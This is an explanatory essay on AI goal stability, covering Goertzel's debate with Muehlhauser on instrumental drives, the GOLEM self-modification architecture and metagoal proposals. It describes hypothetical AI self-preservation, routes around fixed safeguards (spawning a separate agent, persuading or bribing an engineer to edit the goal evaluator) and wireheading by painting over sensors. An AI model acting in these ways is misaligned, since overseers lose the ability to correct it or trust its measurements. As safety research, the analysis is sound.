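Muehlhauser's other main concern was that very different goals can lead to the same behavior. A chess robot can't win games after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. It would also benefit from more computers, energy and money. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom called his version the instrumental convergence thesis and wrote that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation and getting resources, would help with "a wide range of final goals", and that many intelligent agents would therefore likely pursue them.

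In March 2012 Goertzel told Muehlhauser that Omohundro's argument rested on evolutionary ideas. It might hold for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, but perhaps not for what he called a mindplex, a network of minds less distinct from each other than human minds are. He made a similar objection to Bostrom in April. He accepted that the same means could help with many goals, but thought agents would be likely to pursue those means only if the agents were products of something like natural selection. Careful engineers might produce agents that didn't pursue them.

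This objection misses the main argument. Muehlhauser replied that he also considered a world of competing AGIs unlikely, and that the argument did not need one. An intelligent system makes plans to achieve its goals, and if a better plan includes getting more resources, the system has a reason to get them even without rivals. In 2008, Omohundro had likewise contrasted evolution and markets, which remove only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, with a self-improving AI, which would look for every weakness it might have.

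Bostrom explicitly considered a superintelligence with no competitors and argued that it would have especially strong reasons to expand. Even if its goal is only to make 32 paperclips, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it values more. Competition can weaken this incentive, because rivals may already have taken the resources.

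Goertzel's second criticism was that the words "wide range" were "somewhat weaselly", since aims that help with many goals might not help with the goals that people actually give to AIs. Goertzel said the conclusion would follow more easily if Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, but that he himself would reject that premise. Bostrom did introduce his thesis with a version almost that strong, saying that some aims are useful for "almost any final goal" and that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue them. His formal statement is weaker, so Goertzel had found a real gap, though Goertzel didn't name a feasible goal for which resources or survival would be useless.

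Omohundro had also left room for careful engineering, since he defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The disagreement was therefore partly about how to counteract them. Muehlhauser warned that a superhuman AGI would find ways around fixed rules that obstructed its goals. Omohundro gave the example of a system whose designers make it feel nauseous when it changes its own code. Such a system might build a separate agent for the new computations, or add a layer of software on top of the old code and change only that. On this view, a safeguard has to be one of the system's own goals, which is close to what Goertzel hoped to achieve by teaching. The two sides differed on whether teaching would be reliable enough.

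### Beyond optimization

In his April reply, Muehlhauser tried to avoid the word "intelligence" by talking about "optimization power", roughly an agent's ability to shape the world according to its preferences, across a very broad range of preferences and environments. If a machine with enormous optimization power had the final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, it would be very good at doing so "by whatever means necessary".

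Goertzel thought utility-function models were a naive way to describe a superhuman mind. He compared this to a dog viewing a person as an "eating and mating power". People do eat and mate, but that explains little of what they do, and a dog has no concepts for most of the rest. Goertzel bet that most of a supermind's behavior would likewise make no sense in terms of human concepts such as optimization.

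The analogy supports modesty about what people can understand, but it does not show that the optimizing part of a supermind would be unimportant to people. A deer that sees a hunter only as something that kills deer knows nothing about the hunter's job or taste in music, but it knows what matters to its survival. Goertzel's uncertainty also applied to his own predictions. If human concepts can't describe a supermind, people have little basis for saying that it would find a goal stupid and drop it. He partly accepted this when he told Muehlhauser that he did not feel confident making any assertions about a system so much more intelligent than himself.

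Muehlhauser ended his side of the discussion by referring readers to Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which argues that self-improvement leads systems toward a single architecture based on John von Neumann's work in economics. He and Goertzel did not pursue the separate question of whether real systems would face enough pressure to turn their preferences into a utility function.

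### Intuitions on both sides

Goertzel had asked the Singularity Institute to do one of three things in public: reject the Scary Idea, give a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition. He would accept a careful philosophical argument instead of a mathematical one. Muehlhauser agreed that Goertzel had reason to be frustrated. He said the idea was a common view at the institute, but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details.

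Goertzel similarly admitted that he had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could fully support by argument only the claim that this seemed plausible. In his closing message he wrote that "reason is far weaker than intuition" in his own case as well as Muehlhauser's.

He then pointed out that people often start even large projects on a rough intuition, but that stopping someone else's project takes either an extremely strong argument or a great deal of public alarm. The institute's intuitions were therefore not going to stop work on systems like OpenCog. This was a realistic account of how a democratic society treats new projects, but it gave no reason to think his intuition was more likely to be right than the institute's.

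## How was GOLEM meant to keep a fixed goal through self-modification?

Goertzel already had doubts about fixed goals ten years before he debated Muehlhauser. In the 2002 draft that described Novamente's MaximizeFriendliness node, he also explained why the node might not keep the system friendly. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will modify itself in order to be friendly, so its changes will very probably be friendly. But Goertzel thought it almost inevitable that the system would make a small mistake in some rewrite and become slightly worse at telling what is friendly. It would then judge its next rewrite by this less accurate standard, and any new mistake would add to the old one.

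A carpenter has the same problem if he cuts a hundred boards and uses each one as the template for the next. If every cut comes out 1 mm too long, the hundredth board is 10 cm too long. If the errors go in both directions, they partly cancel, but the last board will still typically be about 1 cm off. If he uses the original template for every board, none is more than 1 mm off.

Goertzel considered giving Novamente a second goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness from changing much. He expected this to be very difficult, because a concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its links to other concepts, and a major rewrite changes many of those. For example, the Friendliness node might depend on a concept of harm. If a rewrite narrows "harm" to physical injury, the Friendliness node itself is unchanged, but the system no longer counts humiliating someone as unfriendly. In 2002, the best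 remedy Goertzel could suggest was to have the system live among friendly people. People who talk to each other often tend to keep similar definitions, so the system might keep theirs, though he added that this was not guaranteed.

Goertzel's later design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), keeps the goal in a part of the system that never changes and measures every new version of the system against that part.

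### A judge that stays the same

The idea first appeared in Goertzel's March 2010 blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem*. He divided the problem of safe self-modification into giving the system a beneficial goal and making it "steadfast", meaning that it keeps pursuing the same goals for a long time, whatever they are. The post dealt only with steadfastness. Its title comes from a Chinese friend, who told him that such a system needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals.

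Muehlhauser and Goertzel briefly discussed GOLEM in January 2012, when Goertzel called it his "best stab" at how to build an AI if computing power were no obstacle. The full paper came out of a conference on AGI risks hosted by the University of Oxford that December. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014), the editorial to the resulting journal issue, introduces it among several proposals for safer and more ethical AI. In *GOLEM* (2014), Goertzel aimed for a system that would improve itself enormously, probably be beneficial and be "almost surely not destructive".

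GOLEM is a frame that goes around another AI system, such as OpenCog. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, lists eight parts. In the strictest version, they work as follows:

| Part | What it does | How the system chooses a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GoalEvaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal | Never replaced |
| HistoricalRepository | Stores past actions, internal states and observations | Contents change, structure doesn't |
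| Operating Program | Controls what the system does | Highest expected score, from the Predictor and GoalEvaluator |
| Predictor | Estimates the odds that a candidate program leads to a given future | Best marks from the Tester |
| Searcher | Looks for new programs that do well on a given measure | Quality of the programs it finds, as the Predictor estimates it |
| Memory Manager | Decides what to store and what to delete | No test given |
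| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the past | Never replaced |
| Metaprogram | Runs the searches and installs the winners | Never replaced |

The 2010 version had no Memory Manager, and it put the GoalEvaluator outside the system altogether.

If the designers start from OpenCog, it supplies the first Operating Program, Memory Manager, Predictor and Searcher, the four programs that GOLEM can replace. OpenCog's goal atoms, its attention economy and whatever its teachers have taught it about kindness would therefore be replaceable too. The Metaprogram would keep them only as long as they helped to produce futures that the GoalEvaluator scores highly. Anything the designers want to be permanent has to be in the GoalEvaluator from the start, which fits awkwardly with Goertzel's plan to supply a few seed goals and teach the rest.

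Goertzel called the strictest version a "fixed GOLEM" and described an alternative, the "adaptive GOLEM", in which experience can change every part. He thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe but the adaptive one would learn better, and he still objected to binding an advanced mind to the goals of much less advanced ones. But the adaptive version brings back the carpenter's first method, because the system would use its current GoalEvaluator to choose the next one. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the way goals evolve in systems like this is "not at all well understood". Goertzel's intuition, in the same paper, was that a GOLEM free to update its goals would be more likely to settle on compassion than on megalomania. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel instead looked for stability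 in goals about goal change.

### One cycle

Goertzel's descriptions don't specify the order of the steps, but in one possible cycle of the fixed version, the Operating Program runs for a while and the Memory Manager stores some of what happens. The Metaprogram then uses a fixed rule to divide the available computing time among three searches.

The first search is for a better Predictor. The Searcher proposes candidates, and the Tester gives each one the early part of the record and checks how well it forecasts what came next. The candidate that forecasts best becomes the Predictor.

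The second search is for a better Operating Program. For each candidate $P$, the new Predictor estimates the probability of various possible futures $W$, and the GoalEvaluator gives each future a score $G(W)$, which Goertzel also calls its "utility". The Metaprogram looks for the program with the highest expected score:

$$\text{score}(P) = \sum_W \Pr(W \mid P) \times G(W)$$

The winning program then controls the system's actions. The third search is for a better Searcher, and the Predictor rates the candidates by the programs they find. The cycle then repeats with a better Predictor, Searcher and controlling program, but the same $G$.

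This addresses the first half of the 2002 problem. A new Operating Program may misinterpret the goal, but it plays no part in choosing its successor. The system judges every program by the same standard, so a misinterpretation in one version doesn't become the standard for the next.

### The argument for steadfastness

Goertzel's 2010 argument has four premises:

- The GoalEvaluator works correctly, so a future that fulfils the goal better gets a higher score.
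- The goal includes keeping GOLEM's own structure, so a future in which the structure is gone loses points.
- The Metaprogram installs the Operating Program with the highest expected score among those it has found.
- Nobody interferes with the hardware.

If all four hold, he wrote, one can "very likely prove" that the system will keep its structure while it tries to maximize its goal. He had worked out part of a proof the day before he posted, then put it aside for more practical work. The abstract of the 2014 paper describes an "informal but careful argument", and the 2021 account describes a sketch of a formal one, so the claim was still a conjecture.

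Hard-wiring GOLEM's key parts stops the Metaprogram from replacing them, but the Operating Program could get them changed by acting in the outside world. For example, it could persuade an engineer to edit the GoalEvaluator. The second premise is still needed so that the Metaprogram will not select programs that would do this.

How well this works depends on how much weight the goal gives the structure. Suppose an intact structure is worth 10 points and everything else in the goal is worth up to 90. If the current program scores 60 + 10 = 70, the system would choose a rival that destroys the structure but scores 85 on everything else. The designers could prevent this by giving every future without the structure a score of zero, but the system would then also reject any repair that changed the structure, even one the designers badly wanted.

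The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the Predictor can tell which programs would damage the structure. Goertzel named only the GoalEvaluator and the hardware as things the proof would have to take on trust. He may have had a modest theorem in mind, since in the post he quoted Yudkowsky's explanation that a proof in Friendly AI would be about the AI's thinking, not physical results. It would show that the AI tries to maximize its goal "given its beliefs" and preserves this property as it modifies itself. A steadfast system could therefore remain faithful to its goal but pursue it badly because its beliefs are false. But if one of those false beliefs is about what will happen to its own GoalEvaluator, it may stop pursuing the goal.

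In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) summarize Goertzel as concluding that GOLEM either pursues the goals it had at the start or stops acting altogether. That is believable for crude damage. If the GoalEvaluator gave no scores, the Metaprogram would have no basis for choosing. Even then, the last Operating Program would also have to stop, and none of the eight parts has the job of shutting it down. But if the damage were subtle, such as a fault that reversed the sign of one term in the goal, the GoalEvaluator would keep producing scores and the system would keep acting on them.

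### When the best program is a mistake

In this invented example, a GOLEM system runs a town's water supply. The GoalEvaluator gives 100 points to a future with plenty of clean water, 60 to one with an adequate supply and 0 to one with contaminated water. The Searcher has found two candidates to replace the current program. The table shows the probability of each future.

| Program | Plenty (100) | Adequate (60) | Contaminated (0) | Expected score |
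|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 65.0 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 78.8 |
| B, as predicted | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 91.4 |
| B, in reality | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 42.0 |

The Metaprogram installs B, which is worse than both A and the program it replaces. B draws the reservoirs down quickly, which gives everyone plenty of water in a normal year. In a drought, the little water left picks up bacteria and sediment from the bottom. The record covers ten wet years, so the Predictor has no data on droughts. The Tester scored the Predictor very highly because it forecast those ten years very well.

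The GoalEvaluator still works correctly and gives clean water 100 points, as it did before the change. This unchanged standard is GOLEM's main advantage over the system that worried Goertzel in 2002. Once the drought comes, it will be in the record, so the Tester will mark down any Predictor that would have missed it, and the next Predictor will give B a low score. GOLEM can recognize that B was a mistake because it still has its original standard, whereas a system that had rewritten its own standard might by then rate cloudy water as acceptable.

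The system can recover only if it can survive and undo the mistake, and people may already have died from the water. Recovery also depends on the record. The Memory Manager decides what to delete, and it is one of the programs that GOLEM can replace. A version that saved space by deleting unusual years would remove the evidence that the Tester needs.

A stronger Searcher makes prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose that every candidate is really worth 65 points, like the current program, and that the Predictor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest estimate among a thousand candidates will then be about 81, and among a million about 89, though none of the candidates is better than the current program. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an oil field's value tends to win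 the auction. A GOLEM that searches more widely without predicting more accurately will mostly get better at finding programs that its Predictor overrates.

Backtesting is of limited help because the Tester can only compare forecasts with past events. The most important forecasts for self-modification are about programs that nobody has run, some of them more capable than any in the record.

### Could the system tamper with its judge?

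Tim Tyler, a reader, commented below the 2010 post that the first thing to prove about such a system is that it won't "wirehead" itself. The word comes from experiments in which animals stimulated the pleasure centers of their own brains through a wire. An AI does the equivalent if it raises its score directly without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Yampolskiy (2014), written for the same journal issue as the GOLEM paper, compares this to counterfeiting. Money is meant to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter gets the money without producing either.

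Goertzel replied that GOLEM could wirehead itself only by changing its structure or its GoalEvaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would also show that it won't wirehead. The inference is correct, but the whole difficulty then lies in the proof, which would start by assuming that nobody interferes with the hardware. That assumption has to cover the system's own Operating Program, which may become better at engineering than the people around it.

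GOLEM has a better defense than the reply suggests, because the GoalEvaluator scores possible futures before they happen. Suppose a candidate program would rewrite the GoalEvaluator to give every future 100 points. That future would contain a town with bad water and a broken GoalEvaluator, so the present GoalEvaluator would give it a low score. The high scores that the altered version would give later would not affect this score. Omohundro's chess robot similarly refuses to value checkers because it judges the offer by its current goals.

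The defense fails if the Predictor describes the future wrongly, because the GoalEvaluator evaluates futures only through the Predictor's descriptions. If the Predictor describes a future as "all water sensors read clean", the GoalEvaluator can't distinguish a program that cleans the water from one that paints over the sensors. The Tester can't either, as long as its record also consists of sensor readings. A program could then get a perfect score by painting over the sensors, without changing any of the fixed parts.

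GOLEM's fixed parts can also change without deliberate self-modification. Goertzel's 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back* accepts that even a perfect checkpoint for deliberate self-changes does not prevent ordinary wear, such as corrupted storage, forgetting and quiet tampering, which can erode values slowly and steadily. GOLEM's Metaprogram is a checkpoint of this kind. Engineers can protect a small fixed program from corruption, for example by keeping several copies and comparing them, but GOLEM would need such protection for as long as it ran.

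### A goal in old words

Freezing the GoalEvaluator solves the first half of the 2002 problem. The second half recurs at the interface between the GoalEvaluator and the Predictor, because the two must use the same terms even though the Predictor keeps changing and the GoalEvaluator does not.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey quotes an example from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. An AI might have the reasonable-sounding rule that painlessly killing a person who will die in a microsecond anyway is no crime if it gains some other good. People would not want this AI to be able to redefine how long a microsecond is. In GOLEM, the rule itself would be safe in the GoalEvaluator. But if a new Predictor measured time in different units and nobody adjusted the rule, the same words would permit something quite different.

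A change of units is easy to catch, but it is harder to notice when a definition no longer fits the world. Suppose the goal is to keep people alive, and the designers defined a living person by heartbeat and breathing. If surgeons later routinely replace hearts with pumps that produce no pulse, a frozen GoalEvaluator would classify these patients as dead and give a higher score to an Operating Program that dissuades people from having the operation. This would happen without any program drifting, because the definition the designers wrote would no longer match what they meant.

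In the 2010 post, Goertzel suspected that preserving a formally defined goal was "probably not that hard" if one restricts self-modification a little. He thought it was really hard to build a GoalEvaluator that can revise the details of a goal when circumstances change and still stay true to its spirit, because the spirit of a goal is so subjective. In his friend's metaphor, a child who always takes its parent's advice will be steadfast, but somebody still has to make sure that the advice is good.

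The GoalEvaluator could also be a GOLEM, so that it could improve safely. But it would then need its own fixed evaluator, which Goertzel called the "Chinese Grandparent", and if that were a GOLEM too, it would need another. The series has to end in something that works differently, perhaps a person or hard-wired code. The candidate he discussed most was coherent aggregated volition, his proposal for combining many people's wishes by computer. The GoalEvaluator would then draw on humanity's current wishes, so people could decide for themselves whether a patient without a pulse is alive.

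With this kind of judge, GOLEM keeps a fixed procedure for finding out what the goal is, but the goal itself can change. Goertzel acknowledged that the AI would change what people want, people would change the GoalEvaluator, and the result would not stay consistent forever with the original human goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy note another of his worries, that a process for making inconsistent values consistent can produce values far from the original ones, even if a consistent set existed close to them. A powerful system that gets its score from what people want also poses a practical danger, since it may be easier to change what they want than to provide it.

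Another commenter, Bob Mottram, argued that any system with inflexible goals will eventually die out, because only a vague goal such as survival can fit every environment. Goertzel tended to agree about the very long run, but he was interested in the medium term. If GOLEM held an AI to people's collective goals for long enough, people could gradually grow into something greater. He wrote that someone who became a god in five seconds would in effect have died, but someone who took a thousand years would still be recognizably the same person.

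### What would it cost to run?

A perfect version of GOLEM's search would look at every possible program. Goertzel's post *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (December 2010) describes Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, in terms close to GOLEM's cycle. At each step, AIXI searches all programs for those most likely to achieve the goal, picks the shortest and uses it to choose the next action. Even a limited version, which ignores programs above a certain length or running time, needs massive resources. There are about $10^{30}$ programs that are 100 bits long, the length of about 12 letters of text, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would need 40 billion years to check them all.

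When a reader asked how GOLEM compared with other self-rewriting designs, Goertzel said it could instead use heuristic search, which looks only where good programs seem likely. This weakens the guarantee, and he didn't know how much one would have to assume about the heuristics to prove anything interesting without a "hideously complex" proof. In March 2010 he had called the approach "not extraordinarily impractical", since OpenCog could provide the starting programs. In January 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he didn't know whether anyone would ever be able to build it.

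Freezing the GoalEvaluator can also make each cycle slow. Suppose a cycle compares 1,000 candidate programs on 10,000 possible futures each, and the GoalEvaluator takes one second to judge a future, which is a short time for evaluating a whole world. The evaluations would take 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. The Predictor and the Searcher can become faster from cycle to cycle, but the GoalEvaluator can't, because a faster GoalEvaluator is a different program. The designers could let the system sample fewer futures, but a smaller sample is more likely to miss rare disasters such as the drought.

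Goertzel raised a different practical difficulty in 2021. He expected the first human-level AGIs to grow out of many separate AI components, including commercial ones, rather than one isolated project. GOLEM needs someone who can enclose the whole system and keep the GoalEvaluator in control of every change. A collection of components with different owners might have no such person and no single place to put the GoalEvaluator.

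### Proofs, predictions and benchmarks

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which is older than GOLEM, has a much stricter test for self-modification. One part of this theoretical program acts in the world, and another searches for mathematical proofs about the whole program. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite will yield higher expected utility than continuing the proof search. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the resulting guarantee that every change passing this test is globally optimal, because the proof has already ruled out waiting for a better one.

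In return for this strictness, the Gödel machine may change far more of itself than a fixed GOLEM. *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber's own account, says there are "few limits" to what it might do. It could change how it divides its time between acting and searching for proofs, and it can rewrite the proof searcher. If it already stores memories of past events, it might work out from them that experiments would be useful and rewrite itself to carry them out. The paper's examples still include a permanent goal of maximizing expected future reward. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reconstructs the machine inside a more general scheme, where the utility function and axioms come from outside as data that the program can read but not alter.

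In the waterworks example, GOLEM installed program B because the Predictor estimated its score at 91.4. A Gödel machine would have to prove that B is better, starting from axioms about rainfall, reservoirs and bacteria. If the axioms didn't describe rainfall in enough detail, it would never find a proof and would keep running the current program indefinitely. If they described the climate of the ten wet years as permanent, it could prove that B is better and make the same mistake as GOLEM. Sotala and Yampolskiy make this point with cryptography, where attackers have broken protocols that researchers had proved secure, because the proofs, though correct, relied on false assumptions about the implementation.

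Their survey classes both designs as formal verification, but the two use proof at different stages. The Gödel machine has to prove something before every rewrite. In GOLEM, the designers would prove one theorem in advance about the fixed structure, and the system could then make changes based on estimates. Goertzel called the Gödel machine "an obviously infeasible architecture", and GOLEM is partly an attempt to get a similar assurance with less proof. It needs less because it does not guarantee any individual change.

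Today's self-modifying systems go further in the same direction. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), those based on large language models have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The Gödel Agent lets a model rewrite its own logic. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine change their own source code and use benchmark results to select which descendants to keep. MetaSkill-Evolve adds a slower loop that improves the skill of improving skills, much as GOLEM uses its Searcher to find a better Searcher.

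These systems test their candidates, whereas GOLEM would have to predict what a candidate will do in the world. Testing avoids some of the Predictor's errors, and it is practical for coding because a test takes minutes and a failure does no harm. Nobody can test a waterworks program on ten thousand real towns. The benchmark does the GoalEvaluator's job but measures much less. It scores answers to a set of tasks and doesn't evaluate the future those answers lead to, so a descendant that writes better code but cares less about its users would pass. As *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* notes, higher benchmark scores don't establish that a system is safe, or that it has improved at anything outside the test.

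## Can a system hold to its goals without an unchangeable part?

GOLEM relies on a GoalEvaluator that never changes. Since 2008, Goertzel has worked intermittently on an approach that doesn't need one. In this approach, every part of the system could change, but the changes to its goals would get smaller until the goals settled near a stable state.

A calculator shows how repeated change can lead to stability. If someone enters 1 and keeps pressing the cosine key, with angles in radians, the display shows 0.540, 0.858, 0.654, 0.793 and so on, changing less each time until it settles at 0.739. This number is a fixed point, meaning that its cosine is the same number. In Goertzel's version, each press of the key stands for a round of self-modification, and the number on the display stands for the system's goal. One difficulty is that the calculator reaches 0.739 from any starting number, so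 a system that behaved the same way would end up with the same goal whatever goal it started with.

### Goals that refer to themselves

Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, represented goals that refer to themselves as hypersets, which are sets that can contain themselves. He treated self-modification as a function that the system repeatedly applies to its goals, with some randomness each time, and thought an existing mathematical theory of such processes might apply. Based on this analysis, he thought it plausible that important human goals could survive repeated self-modification. But he warned that he hadn't proved anything, and he left open how serious goal drift would be in practice.

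A reader questioned whether a system should have a separate goal of preserving its goals. An AI whose only goal is to be helpful will keep that goal if keeping it is the best way to help people. If the AI also values preservation for its own sake, it will sometimes help people less in order to defend its goals. The reader agreed that keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it, but asked why a system should keep a goal when that isn't true. This objection is fair if the system can judge what would be helpful. A separate goal of preservation is more useful if the system's judgment is drifting, although a drifting system might also misjudge what it is supposed to preserve.

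In June 2020, Goertzel returned to the subject in a blog post about an AGI that tries to improve its own goals. Its first goal has the form

$$G = \{\text{achieve } A;\ \text{create } G_1 \text{ so that } G_1 > G \text{ and } G \Rightarrow G_1;\ \text{fulfil } G_1\}$$

Here $A$ is something beneficial, such as a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. The expression $G_1 > G$ means that the new goal adds something to the old one, and $G \Rightarrow G_1$ means that the new goal fulfils the spirit of the old one. Since $G_1$ has the same form as $G$, it leads to $G_2$, then $G_3$, and so on.

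If each new goal is faithful to the spirit of the one before, every later goal should in principle be faithful to the first. But each goal includes its own interpretation of "spirit", so small errors could add up, as they do when a carpenter uses each board as the template for the next.

Goertzel asked whether the goals in the series would eventually become almost identical. The limit would have to be a goal that produces itself even though it adds something. No finite goal can do this, but an infinite one can, just as an endless list of 1s stays the same with another 1 at the front. He outlined a way to measure the distance between self-referential goals by turning them into fractals, and thought it plausible that the series would approach its limit by this measure.

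He compared the series to the Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and grows in repeated steps, each adding a smaller triangle to the middle of every side. The first step adds a third of the original area, the second about 15% and the third about 7%. The finished snowflake is 60% larger than the triangle, and more than 90% of that growth comes from the first three steps.

By the hundredth step, the snowflake hardly changes. Similarly, an AI that has already improved itself many times might be confident that its successors will have nearly the same goals. But an AI with human-like goals would be at the start of the series of improvements, where the changes are largest. Goertzel found "no known reason (so far)" to think its goals would avoid radical drift.

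Another reader pointed out that a vague goal could be dangerous even if it was perfectly preserved. An AI with the goal of protecting humanity might decide that it must kill a third of the population because resources are scarce.

### Why not lock the goals in place?

In his December 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel proposed giving an AGI a goal about how its other goals may change. He first considered four more common proposals:

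- making part of the system unchangeable
- adding guardrails to its motivational system
- having one AI act as the guardian of another
- having several AIs watch each other

His "strong feeling" was that none of these would work for an AGI at or above the human level. If some parts of a system can adapt and others can't, the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones. The system could also persuade or bribe someone to change the supposedly unchangeable parts. Human goals are ambiguous and still evolving, so an exact copy of them probably wouldn't be coherent. Guardians would help only if their own motives were suitable.

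These objections also apply to a fixed GOLEM, although GOLEM's goal is supposed to give the system a reason to protect its fixed parts. Bribery is also a problem for metagoals, because an engineer who would edit a locked component for money could edit a metagoal too. Goertzel's answer is to build the metagoal into the system's motives, reasoning and picture of itself, so that the system wants to manage its goals sensibly. He expected this to strongly influence the system's development but not to guarantee anything.

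He proposed two kinds of metagoal. With goal stability, the top-level goals stay roughly the same. With moderated goal evolution, they can change, but only at a modest pace. For example, a household robot might start with the goal of keeping a family healthy. Under goal stability, it would still have that goal ten years later. Under moderated goal evolution, it might gradually come to care more about keeping the family company.

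Goertzel compared goal stability to the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Under moderated evolution, a system also reflects on its goals and adjusts them, but it may never reach an equilibrium. Even if the goals change slowly, they can eventually become very different from the original ones.

### The contraction condition

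The simplest goal-stability metagoal tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last:

$$d\big(G(t+N),\,G(t)\big) < c \cdot d\big(G(t),\,G(t-N)\big), \qquad c < 1$$

Here $G(t)$ is the system's set of goals at time $t$, $N$ is the length of a step, and $d$ measures how different two sets of goals are. If $c$ is 0.8 and the first change has a size of 1, the second must be smaller than 0.8 and the third smaller than 0.64. All the changes add up to less than 5, so the goals settle down.

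This is a different guarantee from staying close to the goal the designers intended. To get that, each step has to reduce the distance from the intended goal, allowing for new mistakes. Suppose each step leaves at most 0.8 of the existing distance $e_n$ and adds at most 0.05 of new error:

$$e_{n+1} \le 0.8\,e_n + 0.05$$

In the worst case, a system that starts at a distance of 1 moves to 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.85, and then to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.73. The table compares it with a system that makes the same new errors but never corrects them.

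| Steps | Distance with correction | Distance without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 6.00 |

Without correction, the distance grows without limit, but with correction it approaches 0.25, where each step removes 0.05 and adds 0.05. Goertzel likewise expected a real system to keep moving slightly, because its surroundings and its own thinking would keep disturbing its goals. He called this movement a "tremor" and compared it to that of a damped spring that gets random kicks.

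In 2026 Goertzel described the metagoal as steadily reducing the system's distance from its intended goals, but the 2024 inequality only compares one change with the next. A system that no longer cares about people could satisfy the inequality by changing less and less. To prevent this, the designers would have to build the intended goals into the inequality.

### What is proved and what is sketched?

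The mathematics behind goal stability is the Contraction Mapping Theorem, a standard result with a rigorous proof. Let $F$ be a function that turns the system's present state into its later state. Because chance plays a part, Goertzel defines a state here as a set of probabilities for everything the system might be doing. The theorem applies if $F$ always brings any two states closer together:

$$d\big(F(x),F(y)\big) \le c \cdot d(x,y), \qquad c < 1$$

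There is then exactly one fixed point, and repeated use of $F$ leads to it from every starting point.

Goertzel only sketched the argument that a system with his metagoal would meet this condition, and the sketch has a gap. The metagoal compares successive changes in one system, while the theorem compares two systems in different states. Suppose two robots have goals at 0 and 10 on some scale, and both move up by 1, then 0.75, then 0.5625, and so on. They satisfy the metagoal with $c$ at 0.8, but they end up at 4 and 14, still 10 apart. Goertzel argues that stabilizing the goals will also stabilize the rest of the system. That may be true of each robot, but it doesn't bring the two together.

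This gap helps designers who want to preserve particular goals. If the condition held everywhere, a system that started with kind goals and one that started with cruel goals would end up with the same mix of goals, just as the calculator always ends at 0.739. To preserve kindness, designers would need a contraction that applies only in a neighborhood of kind goals and has its fixed point there, and they would have to show that the system never leaves that neighborhood.

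Goertzel described his proofs as "roughly sketched" and listed seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the system might spend too little effort on the metagoal, or its surroundings might disturb its goals faster than it can correct them. Its behavior might change in sudden jumps, or it might have several stable sets of goals and switch between them. Self-modification might also gradually weaken the metagoal.

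Rare disasters are also on the list. In the earlier example, suppose that one step in a hundred, on average, adds an extra error of 10. This raises the long-run average distance only from 0.25 to 0.75. But after a disaster that takes the distance to about 10.25, the system needs 12 steps to get back below 1, and it may do a lot of harm in that time.

The last item is a poor measure of distance. If $d$ compares only the wording of goals, it would miss a change in what a word such as "harm" means to the system, and the condition would still hold while the system's goals drifted.

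### Letting the rules change too

In the simplest version, the system can't change the metagoal or the measure of distance. Goertzel wanted to avoid unchangeable parts, so he described two more flexible versions. In the first of these, the system can change its metagoal, but each change has to be smaller than the last. In the second, it can also change the measure of distance, on the grounds that a smarter system will find smarter ways to compare goals.

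A changing measure could make drift look smaller than it is, like measuring a growing child with a stretching ruler. Goertzel's rule partly prevents this by using the present measure for both of the changes it compares. It also requires the new measure to be close to the present one, as measured by the present one. But a series of small revisions could still remove something from the measure, such as whether the system tells the truth. To analyze this case, Goertzel imagined a permanent "super-metric" for comparing goals, metagoals and measures all at once. The system itself wouldn't use the super-metric, and he didn't prove that following the changing measures would shrink distances as measured by the super-metric.

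For a system with vast computing resources, he suggested a less gradual method based on Schauder's theorem. This guarantees a fixed point under looser conditions, which for an AI would mean roughly the following:

- Small changes in the system lead to small changes in its later behavior.
- A weighted average of two workable patterns of behavior is also workable.
- The system stays within a limited range of possible designs, for example because its hardware is limited.

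The system would simulate many possible versions of itself and look for changes that alter its goals only slowly. Schauder's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the system will reach it. The center of a spinning record, for example, is a fixed point, but a speck of dust near the edge keeps circling and never gets there. Goertzel relied on the system's search to find the fixed point, and his conclusion is again plausible but not proven.

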